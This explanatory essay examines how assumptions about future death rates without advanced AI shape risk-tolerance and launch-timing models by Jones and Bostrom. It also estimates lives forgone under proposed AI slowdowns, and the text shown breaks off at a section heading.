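# How fast death rates would fall without advanced AI, and why AI risk calculations depend on it

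## What the mortality baseline is and how it is measured

Some researchers and campaigners want to slow or halt work on advanced AI, meaning systems much more capable than today's, so that there is more time to make it safe. Others answer that people would die during the delay who might have been saved, since advanced AI might speed up medicine enough to prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), citing the 170,000 people who die every day. The dispute depends in part on how many additional deaths a delay would cause, and on the baseline used to count them.

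A mortality baseline is the path of death rates that an analyst assumes for a world without advanced AI. Death rates on that path change with conventional progress, meaning medical and public-health progress made without AI systems much more capable than today's. This includes new drugs, better surgery, wider vaccination, falling tobacco use and the AI tools that laboratories already use. Analysts need the baseline to count forgone lives, which are deaths that happen because a life-saving technology arrives later than it could have. Suppose advanced AI is still on hold in 2045, and an ordinary new drug saves a woman who would have died of heart failure that year at today's death rates. Her death counts as a forgone life only if the delay outlasts the extra years the drug gives her.

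The simplest baseline keeps today's death rates for ever, which amounts to forecasting zero conventional progress. Using it means assuming either that no treatment will improve and no existing drug will reach people who now go without, or that new harms will exactly cancel every gain. In a 2023 explainer on life expectancy, Britain's Office for National Statistics calls unchanging death rates "an extremely unlikely scenario". Zero progress is not a safe lower bound either, because death rates can rise, as they do in wars and pandemics. Bostrom holds the death rate constant in most of his calculations, but he grants that effective anti-ageing therapies found without AI could make the best launch date considerably later.

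The baseline's effect on AI risk calculations depends first on where models use it and whether it enters both sides of their comparison. The number of lives a delay would fail to save depends on who dies now, at what ages and from what causes. Past death rates show how fast mortality has normally declined and which measures caused the decline. Gains in life expectancy have recently slowed in the longest-lived countries, and forecasters disagree about what comes next. Drug companies get fewer new medicines per dollar of research than they once did, which affects how much progress future spending can buy. A treatment for ageing would break any of these trends, so the chance of finding one without advanced AI needs a separate estimate. Comparing a range of baselines then shows how much each one changes a model's acceptable AI risk and recommended delay.

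### Death rates and two kinds of life expectancy

A death rate, or hazard, is the chance per year that a person alive now dies. It depends heavily on age, so demographers use a separate rate for each age and sex and list these rates in a life table.

Period life expectancy is the average length of life if today's death rates at each age never changed. Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) explains the calculation, which follows an imaginary group of newborns. If infants die at a rate of 5 per 1,000 in a given year, 995 of 1,000 newborns reach their first birthday. Those 995 then face the death rate of one-year-olds in the same year, the survivors face the rate of two-year-olds, and so on until everyone has died. The average number of years lived is the period life expectancy at birth. A real baby born this year, however, will turn fifty under the death rates of fifty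 years from now. Cohort life expectancy is the average number of years that people born in a given year actually live.

Period life expectancy can differ from how long people born that year live on average. Suppose that everybody reaches 70, half die at that age, and the rest die at 90. Period life expectancy is then 80. If medicine improves so that only a quarter die at 70 by the time this year's babies reach that age, those babies will live 85 years on average (a quarter of 70 plus three quarters of 90). The period figure of 80 was still correct, because it described death rates in the year they were born.

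Real gaps are often larger. Newborns in France in 1930 had a period life expectancy of 57 years but lived 69 years on average, according to Our World in Data's *On average, people have lived much longer than the period life expectancy*. For babies born in the UK in 2024, the Office for National Statistics' *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) puts period life expectancy at 83.3 years for girls and 79.4 for boys, and cohort life expectancy at 90.2 for girls and 86.9 for boys. The gap is smaller for older people because they have less time to benefit from falling death rates. A British woman aged 26 in 2026 can expect 58.0 more years on the period measure and 62.6 on the cohort measure.

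The French cohort figure is close to a measurement, because almost all of that generation has died, but the British one depends on a forecast. The Office for National Statistics assumes that death rates up to age 90 will fall 1.1% a year in the long run, with the improvement fading to nothing between 91 and 110. It also publishes a low variant at 0.5% and a high one at 1.9%. For girls born in 2024, these give cohort life expectancies of 87.1 and 94.0 years, a difference of almost seven years. Even the low variant includes some improvement, whereas an analyst who takes remaining life expectancy from a period table implicitly assumes none.

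### The Gompertz law, and what a fall in death rates is worth

Translating a percentage fall in death rates into years of life takes one more fact. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that over much of adult life death rates rise exponentially with age. In symbols, the death rate at age x is

m(x) = a · e^(b·x)

where a sets the general level and b, the slope, sets how steeply the rate climbs. Death rates for American men in 2010–2019 follow the curve from age 40 onwards with a slope of about 0.085, as *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* reports. A slope of 0.09, meaning that death rates rise about 9% with each year of age, is a fair round figure for rich countries. At that slope the death rate doubles every 7.7 years of age (ln 2 / 0.09), which agrees with the usual rule of thumb of about eight years.

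Because the death rate doubles with every 7.7 years of age, halving it at every age gives each person the rate that people 7.7 years younger had before. A 70-year-old, for example, would have the old rate for age 62.3. The whole curve moves 7.7 years to the right, and life expectancy at birth rises by almost exactly that much. More generally, if death rates at all ages fall to a fraction k of their old level, the curve moves by ln(1/k) / b years, where b is the exponential rate at which the death rate rises with age.

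By the same reasoning, if death rates at every age fall by a proportion r each year, the curve moves r / b years to the right every year. With r at 1% and b at 0.09, that is 0.11 years per calendar year, or about 1.1 years of period life expectancy per decade. *Linking period and cohort life-expectancy linear increases in Gompertz proportional hazards models* (Missov and Lenart, 2011) credits this result to the demographer James Vaupel and adds the cohort version: if period life expectancy rises by g years per year, cohort life expectancy rises by about g / (1 − g). A period gain of 1.1 years per decade therefore corresponds to a cohort gain of about 1.25 years per decade. Conversely, if a country's period life expectancy grows by 2.5 years a decade, its death rates must be falling by about 2.25% a year.

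Two checks suggest that the rule holds outside the algebra. Vaupel's *How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy* (1985) used Swedish life tables for 1982, without assuming a Gompertz curve, and found that a 1% cut in death rates at all ages would lengthen men's lives by about 0.15% and women's by about 0.13%. That is roughly 0.11 years on a life expectancy of 73 for men and 0.10 years on 79 for women, compared with 0.11 under the rule. The second check is against the British projections. If death rates fall 1.1% a year, the rule predicts 6.1 extra years of period life expectancy over half a century, while the projected gains between 2024 and 2074 are 5.0 years for women and 5.6 for men. Some shortfall is expected because the official projections assume that progress fades above age 90.

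The gain in life expectancy also depends on the slope, which is how steeply death rates rise with age. With a steeper slope, the same percentage cut in death rates adds fewer years, since people reach high death rates sooner. Vaupel took slopes of 0.08 and 0.12 as roughly bracketing the developed countries. If death rates fall by a steady 1% a year, life expectancy rises by about 12.5 years per century at the lower slope and 8.4 at the higher.

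For people already alive, the added years depend on age. The figures below are for a population that follows the Gompertz law exactly, with a slope of 0.09 and a period life expectancy of about 81 at birth.

| Age now | Years left at today's death rates | Extra years if all death rates halve at once | Extra years if death rates fall 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 51.0 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
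| 65 | 19.6 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| 80 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

As the right-hand column shows, steady conventional progress of 1% a year adds about five years to a 30-year-old's life expectancy but only half a year to an 80-year-old's. The first figure is close to the official British gap of 4.6 years for a woman of 26. Most people who will die in the next decade or two are already old, and slow progress comes too late to help them much.

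The rule's most serious weakness is that it assumes equal percentage cuts in death rates at every age. Death rates have often not fallen that way. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2019), in *Compensation Effect of Mortality*, fitted curves to United Nations life tables for 241 countries and regions and found that populations with lower death rates in early adulthood tend to have death rates that rise more steeply with age. The curves converge at an age of about 94.5, which has not changed during fifty years of declining mortality. Under this pattern, a country that halves its death rate at 40 achieves a much smaller percentage cut at 85. Most of the years of life still to be gained are at high ages. Vaupel calculated that in the Swedish life table for women, deaths between 74 and 84 take away four times as many years of life as deaths in the first ten years after birth. The rule should therefore use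 the rate of decline for ages of roughly 65 to 95, because an average weighted toward younger ages will overestimate the years gained.

The Gompertz curve fits less well at the extremes of age. Infants die at higher rates than the formula implies, and accidents and violence raise the rates of young adults above it, though in rich countries these deaths are too few to matter much. After about age 80, death rates appear to climb more slowly than Gompertz predicted, but some of that slowing may come from bad records, as the title of *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* suggests. Kirkwood (2015) notes in *Deciphering death* that researchers have given up the idea of a fundamental law of mortality after finding other patterns in other species and in very old people. These exceptions do little harm to a rule for turning percentages into years, as long as the answer is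 treated as approximate.

### Life expectancy, maximum lifespan and healthy lifespan

Arguments about medicine and long life often confuse life expectancy, maximum lifespan and healthy lifespan. Life expectancy is the average length of life, maximum lifespan is the age the longest-lived people reach, and healthy lifespan is the number of years a person spends in good health. Conventional progress can raise life expectancy a good deal while hardly changing maximum lifespan.

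In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the biologist William Mair discusses another group's analysis of the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. He says that average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not. Medicine had let more people reach old age by reducing deaths earlier in life, but it had not slowed ageing. Mair adds that nobody had put a strategy for slowing ageing into practice, so we cannot tell from this record whether one would work. Evidence from birth cohorts is less settled. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* defines the upper limit of lifespan as the youngest age at which the Gompertz curve would reach a death rate of two thirds a year. That age did not change for centuries in some countries, but the study projects a rapid rise for people born between 1910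 and 1940.

This disagreement affects how well the Gompertz conversion works, because the conversion assumes that death rates fall by the same percentage at every age. If they did, the record age at death would rise about as fast as the average. If the record stands still while the average rises, death rates have fallen by a smaller percentage at the oldest ages, as Gavrilova and Gavrilov's converging curves imply. The conversion will then overstate future gains unless someone finds a way to lower death rates among the very old.

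Lifespan can increase without an equal increase in healthy lifespan. Zhang and Gems (2026), in *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*, studied nematode worms under treatments that lengthen their lives. Where a treatment flattened the slope of the mortality curve, which biologists had long interpreted as slower ageing, the worms spent their extra time in a decrepit state. Where it lowered the general level of the curve, they gained healthy life. The result may not apply to people, but it is a reason not to assume that an added year of life is a healthy one. Published figures for healthy life expectancy don't show how many healthy years people will have in future because, as the Office for National Statistics points out, statisticians calculate them on a period basis, which assumes that today's death rates never change.

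## Where the baseline enters models of AI risk

Any model that weighs the medical benefits of advanced AI against its dangers has to compare the death rate with the technology to the baseline death rate without it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and Nick Bostrom have each built such a model. They disagree about whose lives count and what the decision is, but both assume that the death rate would stay constant without AI.

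### Jones's adoption rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth and longer lives. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. The numbers below come from the working paper.

Jones imagines a planner who decides once, today, whether to adopt an advanced AI. Adoption has a probability δ (delta) of killing everybody immediately. If it does not, consumption per person grows faster than before, and people may also die at a lower rate. The planner adopts the AI if

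U(g0, m0) < (1 − δ) · U(gai, mai)

U is total welfare, added up over everyone alive now or in the future. The letter g stands for the yearly growth of consumption per person and m for the yearly death rate, with 0 marking the world without AI and "ai" the world with it. Extinction counts as zero welfare, so the planner multiplies the welfare of the AI world by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The highest risk worth taking, δ*, makes the two sides equal:

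δ* = 1 − U(g0, m0) / U(gai, mai)

In Jones's model, the tolerable risk depends on the mortality baseline, m0. A lower m0 raises the welfare that the planner would give up by gambling on AI.

To calculate U, Jones first needs a score for one year of one person's life, which economists call utility. For a person who consumes c in a year, he uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant that sets how much it is worth to be alive. When γ is greater than 1, the last term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so utility can approach ū but never pass it. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption, based on American estimates that put a year of life at about $250,000 when consumption is about $40,000 per person. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, a year of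 life has a utility of 6 now and 6.5 at twice the consumption, and its utility approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit.

The planner adds these scores over time and over people. The population grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m (this b is not the slope of the Gompertz law), and the planner discounts future welfare at a rate ρ (rho) per year. With N0 people and consumption c0 today, the total is

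U(g, m) = N0 · ū / (ρ − b + m) + N0 · [c0^(1−γ) / (1−γ)] / (ρ − b + m + (γ−1)·g)

Both denominators add the death rate, m, to the discount rate. A lower m therefore gives future years more weight, just as a lower discount rate would.

Jones sets ρ − b at 1%. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, forever. With AI, consumption grows 10% a year and the death rate either stays at 1% or halves to 0.5%.

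When γ = 2 and N0 and c0 are set to 1, welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. Faster growth alone raises it to 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7, so the tolerable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If the death rate also halves, welfare becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the tolerable risk rises to 29.0%. Jones also calculates cutoffs for a "singularity", in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

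| γ | 10% growth, death rate stays at 1% | 10% growth, death rate halves | Infinite consumption, death rate stays at 1% | Infinite consumption, death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

### Why longer lives outweigh wealth

With γ at 2, infinite wealth raises the tolerable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. Jones's formula gives 25.8% for a halved death rate even if AI adds nothing to growth. A year of life already scores 6 out of a possible 7, so more wealth can add at most 1, which justifies little risk of losing the 6. A lower death rate adds further years worth 6 or more each. Jones writes that mortality gains and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both change the number of years lived, so the diminishing returns that limit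 the value of wealth don't apply to extra years.

Jones makes the same point with an annual extinction risk. If the chance of extinction each year is δ and the chance of ordinary death is m, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)·T). Only the sum matters, so lowering the ordinary death rate by one percentage point exactly offsets one percentage point of extinction risk. This equivalence is also a weak point because, as Jones notes, many people feel that a 10% chance of everyone dying is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person faces the same odds either way. Someone who feels this way would accept less risk than his cutoffs allow.

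When γ is high, consumption almost drops out of the calculation, and the tolerable risk approaches a much simpler expression:

1 − (ρ − b + mai) / (ρ − b + m0)

With Jones's inputs, the cutoff in this limit is 1 − 1.5%/2%, or 25%, which is why the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are a little above 25% whenever the death rate halves. The limit depends only on the two death rates and the discount rate. If ordinary medicine would have lowered the death rate to 0.5% anyway, the mortality gain disappears, and the planner would accept only the few percentage points of risk that growth alone can justify.

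A planner who cares more about the distant future is even more sensitive to death rates. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% in the singularity case. With γ at 2 and no mortality gain, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. With a halved death rate, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. The denominator is now 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so the same half-point difference in death rates makes the AI future look about eleven times as valuable. This is partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones addresses this with a second example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives a fixed span. Doubling that span doubles total welfare if the planner does not discount, and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

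### Does halving the death rate double a lifetime?

Jones describes a fall in the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5% as a doubling of life expectancy from 100 years to 200. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also described the benefit to general readers as "a chance to live to 200". The doubling depends on the constant-hazard assumption, a simplification in which a person's death rate is the same at every age and in every future year. Under this assumption, someone with an annual chance m of dying lives 1/m years on average, so halving the death rate doubles life expectancy.

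Under the Gompertz law, however, halving death rates at every age adds only about eight years of life. Doubling an 80-year life would take about ten successive halvings, leaving death rates at every age below a thousandth of their present level. Jones suggests that an AI capable of 10% growth might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. If such cures halved death rates at every age, they would add about eight years of life, whereas the 29% cutoff is for a gain of a hundred years.

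The best reply is that m is the share of the whole population that dies each year, not any one person's death rate. In a population whose size and age structure never change, life expectancy is exactly one divided by that share. If one person in 80 dies each year and a newborn takes each place, people live 80 years on average. On this reading, permanently halving the death rate does double life expectancy, whatever the age pattern. Jones also points out that the change is large and that his simple models are not meant to give an exact answer.

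The reply makes the arithmetic work, but it changes what "halving" means. If every age-specific death rate halved tomorrow, deaths would halve in the first year and then climb again as the survivors grew old. Once the population stabilised, people would live 88 years on average instead of 80, and about one in 88 would die each year, so the population-wide death rate would be about 9% lower than before. To halve it permanently, medicine would have to come close to stopping ageing. Jones's cutoffs of 25% to 30% therefore apply to an AI that nearly stops ageing, not to one that only cures the main diseases of old age.

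Neither the objection nor the reply concerns the baseline. Jones states that the birth rate, death rate and growth rate are "exogenous and constant", meaning he sets them outside the model and holds them fixed. His list of what the analysis omits includes spending on AI safety and the option of waiting, but not medical progress without AI.

In Jones's world without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and so doubles every 35 years, but medical treatment never improves. Jones expects AI to lengthen lives because life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and that reasoning applies to ordinary growth too. He and Robert Hall made the general argument in an earlier article. As Bostrom summarises it, they argued that richer societies spend a larger share of their income on extending life because each extra unit of consumption matters less to them. A baseline consistent with that work would have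 m0 falling as c grew.

### What Houlden's extension adds

Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024), a forum post that summarises and extends Jones's paper, adds other assumptions about the world without AI. Houlden starts from Jones's simpler model, in which the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction every year. In Jones's results, a planner with γ = 1 runs the AI for 40 years, at a total risk of one in three, while a planner with γ = 2 stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. The model assumes no growth once the AI is off.

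Houlden assumes 2% growth in the years without AI. This cuts the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15 when γ is close to 1, but hardly changes it in most other cases. He then lets the planner pause before running AI, so that safety research can lower the yearly risk. A six-month pause that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% is worthwhile only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and the planner either discounts the future little or gets the larger cut in risk. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by about 0.4% in the cases where it isn't worthwhile.

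He also calculates the best length for a pause if risk keeps falling as the pause continues. A five-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. These results call for caution because Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code behind them had settled on local optima, and that corrected code finds worthwhile pauses for some additional settings.

Economic growth and safer AI both make the world without AI more attractive, so Houlden's changes generally strengthen the case for caution. But he leaves out falling death rates. In Jones's results for γ of 2 or more, higher consumption barely matters, while lower mortality matters enormously. Adding ordinary growth was therefore likely to have a modest effect, and we can infer little from it about the effect of ordinary medical progress.

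### Bostrom's go/no-go rule

Bostrom asks the narrower question of when the world should launch superintelligence if the aim is to maximise the remaining years of people alive today. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His calculation therefore counts the years those people would lose to extinction but leaves out the loss of future generations. Some readers of the version he posted on a forum objected strongly, and one argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a better view and deserves study on its own.

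His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have 40 years left on average, he assumes, or 1,400 if the launch succeeds. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

and so whenever x is below 97.1%. If success adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left, the same sum gives a tolerable risk of 33.3%.

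Both lifetimes are rough estimates. Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. That life expectancy is a period figure, so it assumes death rates won't fall in the future. It also understates how long people who have reached 30 will live, because they have survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

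In its general form, the rule also allows for a better quality of life after a successful launch. Write m0 for the death rate now, m1 for the rate afterwards, and q0 and q1 for the quality of a year of life before and after. The planner should launch if

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the tolerable risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case and from 33.3% to 66.7% in the 60-year case.

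The baseline matters far more in the 60-year case than in the 1,400-year case. If people would live a decade longer without AI, the gain from AI would be almost unchanged in the 1,400-year case but would halve in the 60-year case, from 20 years to 10. Bostrom presents the 60-year case as modest, with ageing itself perhaps still untreated. Yet under the Gompertz law, 20 extra years would require death rates at every age to fall by about five sixths. If conventional progress steadily cut death rates by 1% a year, a 30-year-old would gain about five years.

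### When to launch

A planner who can wait faces a different sum, since safety research may reduce the risk while ordinary deaths continue. Bostrom writes the expected remaining years of someone alive today, if the launch comes t years from now, as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

Here m0 is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m1 is 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today is p0, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The term before the plus sign is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The term after it multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years the person can then expect to live.

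Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the optimal delay:

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p0 · (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
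| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless unless the initial risk is extreme.

The formula is easier to interpret after a little rearranging. It tells the planner to wait until the risk has fallen to

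(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and then to launch. The risk at the start does not appear in this expression, so it affects only how long the wait lasts. With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%. If the risk today is 20% it takes eight months to get there, and if the risk is 50% it takes more than nine years.

The threshold balances the gain from one more year of safety work against the people who would die in that year and miss the 1,400 years. The higher m0 is, the more risk the planner accepts at launch instead of waiting for a safer system. In Jones's formula the baseline affects only the welfare of the world without AI, but in Bostrom's it determines both how long people live while they wait and how many of them are still alive for the launch.

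Bostrom then adds a yearly discount rate, again written ρ, for people who care less about the distant future. This changes the denominator to m0 + ρ + r, which lowers the threshold. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the table grows to 2.6 years. A better quality of life after the launch raises the threshold, but never above (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r), which is about 34% when safety improves 10% a year. The death rate and the discount rate affect this limit in the same way, and at 2.5% and 3% their effects are similar in size. The mortality baseline therefore matters less to an analyst who discounts heavily.

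In his more elaborate models, researchers make steady safety progress before a sufficiently advanced system exists, very fast progress in the first months after they have one to study, and slower progress later. The models also let each extra year of life be worth a little less than the one before, which Jones's model does not. In one scenario, the system arrives in five years, and safety improves 5% a year until then. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system arrives if launching today would carry a 50% risk, and for about nine months if it would carry a 20% risk.

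### Where Bostrom relaxes the assumption

Bostrom is more open than Jones about his baseline. In a footnote to the 40-year figure, he says he will consider scenarios in which life expectancy rises without advanced AI, and he later lists constant background mortality among the simplifications of his first models. He then lets the death rate change, but only once, when researchers could launch superintelligence but have not yet done so. In one set of calculations it drops to the post-launch level of 1/1,400, and in another it doubles. He thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, whereas new weapons could kill people quickly.

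Bostrom argues that the mere prospect of a treatment for ageing could justify a longer wait for superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. They would then expect about as many deaths from a 50-year wait as they now expect from a wait of less than ten years, since the last 45 years would count as only four and a half. He considers such breakthroughs more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away.

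Elsewhere in the paper, he does assume gradual medical progress. When he asks which age groups are worst off, he notes that the young can expect many decades of it. He extrapolates recent trends in rich countries and suggests that people of around 80 have the shortest total life expectancy, because they are too old to gain much from future medicine and too young to have already reached a very old age. His timing formula leaves this progress out, so a child and an 80-year-old both face a 2.5% chance of dying every year until the launch.

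That single rate causes a separate problem, even if medicine doesn't improve. Bostrom chose 2.5% because it gives people an average of 40 remaining years, but it also implies that one person in 40 dies each year. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites add up to about 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, when they are old. A constant rate brings many of those deaths forward, which makes a short wait look about three times as deadly as it would be. This pushes the formula towards launching too early, and most of the delays in his tables are short. Jones's 1% is much closer to the share of people who die each year, but it implies that everyone, including the very old, has an average of 100 years left. No constant rate can match both the number of deaths next year and the number of years people have left.

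Letting the death rate vary with age would fix this. A rate that also falls over time would be a further change, which Bostrom's one-off jumps don't replace. None of his timing tables include the gradual improvement in death rates that Britain's official statisticians project.

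## How many lives a delay forgoes

Outside the formal models, the case against delay usually rests on a single number, the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, or 62 million a year. This matches the United Nations' projection for 2024, which Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) gives as 62.39 million deaths, or 170,463 a day. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025) gives 63.14 million deaths for 2025, or 172,975 a day, from the same set of projections. These projections are still the UN's latest, and Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) gives July 2027 as the date of the next update.

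### Who cites the daily toll

Opponents of a pause often count the daily toll as lives lost for each day of waiting. On that reasoning, a one-year pause would lose 62 million lives, and a ten-year pause more than 600 million. Bostrom uses the number more carefully, to show that a world without superintelligence is dangerous too, and he compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to risk bypass surgery. His timing formula uses the 2.5% yearly death rate, not the toll. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, quotes the toll as an example of why Bostrom accepts a fairly large risk of disaster.

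Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide, write that "Delaying superintelligence literally costs lives" in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They then take this back, because they expect superintelligence to kill the same people. A delay forgoes lives only if the launch would have gone well, so an analyst who gives the launch a 20% chance of killing everyone should cut any estimate of forgone lives by a fifth.

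At today's number of deaths, the daily toll is the most lives that a day's delay could forgo. The loss would be that large only if AI medicine reached everyone on the day it arrived and prevented every death, including deaths from accidents and violence, and if doctors would have made no progress without it. The assumption that it would reach everyone immediately matters less than the others.

### The gap between two paths

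Forgone lives are the difference between two paths of annual deaths, one with AI arriving on time and one with AI arriving late. Let M be the number of deaths a year without advanced AI, and A the number once AI medicine is fully in use. The roll-out takes time, so let f(s) be the share of the full benefit that patients receive s years after AI arrives, starting at 0 and ending at 1.

If AI arrives today, the number of deaths it prevents by year T is (M − A) times the sum of f over the years from 0 to T. If it arrives D years late, the sum runs only from 0 to T − D. The on-time world is therefore ahead by (M − A) times the sum of f over the last D years before T. Provided the roll-out has finished by then, f equals 1 in each of those years, which leaves

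forgone lives ≈ D × (M − A)

The total number of lives forgone does not depend on the roll-out curve. Suppose AI medicine eventually halves annual deaths from 63 million to 31.5 million, and the benefit spreads evenly over twenty years. If the roll-out starts a year late, it is one twentieth behind in each of those years, and about 1.6 million more people die each year. After twenty years the extra deaths total 31.5 million, and from then on annual deaths are the same with or without the delay. A five-year or forty-year roll-out gives the same total over a shorter or longer period.

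The total depends on the baseline. If conventional progress would have cut annual deaths by 15% before AI medicine was fully in use, M is 53.6 million instead of 63 million, and a one-year delay forgoes about 22 million lives. At a steady 1% a year, that cut would take about 16 years. The 22 million figure assumes AI medicine would bring annual deaths down to 31.5 million with or without the conventional progress, as it would if it cured the same diseases sooner. If it instead halved the remaining deaths, the delay would forgo about 27 million lives. The right figure depends on how much the two kinds of progress overlap, which nobody can measure yet.

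The formula also assumes that a delay moves the whole AI path back by D years, but the effective delay could be shorter. Regulators and hospitals could prepare during a pause, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that narrowly focused AI tools could keep speeding up biomedical research.

### Why annual deaths are rising

Annual deaths are rising even though medicine is improving, because the world's population is growing older. The UN projects 122.9 million deaths in 2100, almost twice today's number. Ritchie and Mathieu explain in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) that deaths should keep rising until they overtake births and the world's population starts to shrink.

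Deaths rose by about 746,000 between 2024 and 2025. If they keep rising at that pace, they will reach about 78 million in 2045. M should be the annual number of deaths while AI medicine is spreading, so the later AI medicine arrives, the more lives each year of delay forgoes. If it halved deaths around 2045, a one-year delay would forgo 39 million lives.

An analyst who takes M from the UN's projections and then subtracts 15% for conventional progress counts the same progress twice, because those projections already assume that people will live longer. The 15% cut is appropriate for a baseline that starts from today's death rates.

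### What an extra year or two would cost

The most prominent recent call for a slowdown came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make the models safer. He was not asking for a halt. He also expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account a slowdown would delay cures. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An earlier cure might have saved him, although that cure came from conventional progress.

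In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits. As a first step, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes this as hopelessly inadequate. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

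The formula gives the number of lives forgone under each of these proposals, if AI medicine would bring annual deaths down to 31.5 million and the launch succeeds.

| Delay | Forgone lives, death rates otherwise unchanged | Forgone lives, conventional progress cuts deaths 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.2 million | 0.8 million |
| 1 year | 31.5 million | 22 million |
| 2 years | 63 million | 44 million |
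| 10 years | 315 million | 220 million |

The top row is probably too high for Anthropic's rule, because the company can keep working with its older models during the 14 days and its competitors don't have to wait. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and very advanced AI. Even if every wait delayed the whole field, six waits would total 84 days, or about 7 million lives on the higher estimate.

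The bottom row is less reliable than the others because much can change in ten years. If conventional progress continued at 1% a year during the delay, the estimate of 220 million would fall to about 195 million. An ageing population would raise it. For a delay of a year or two, both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about what AI medicine could achieve.

### Postponed deaths and lost years

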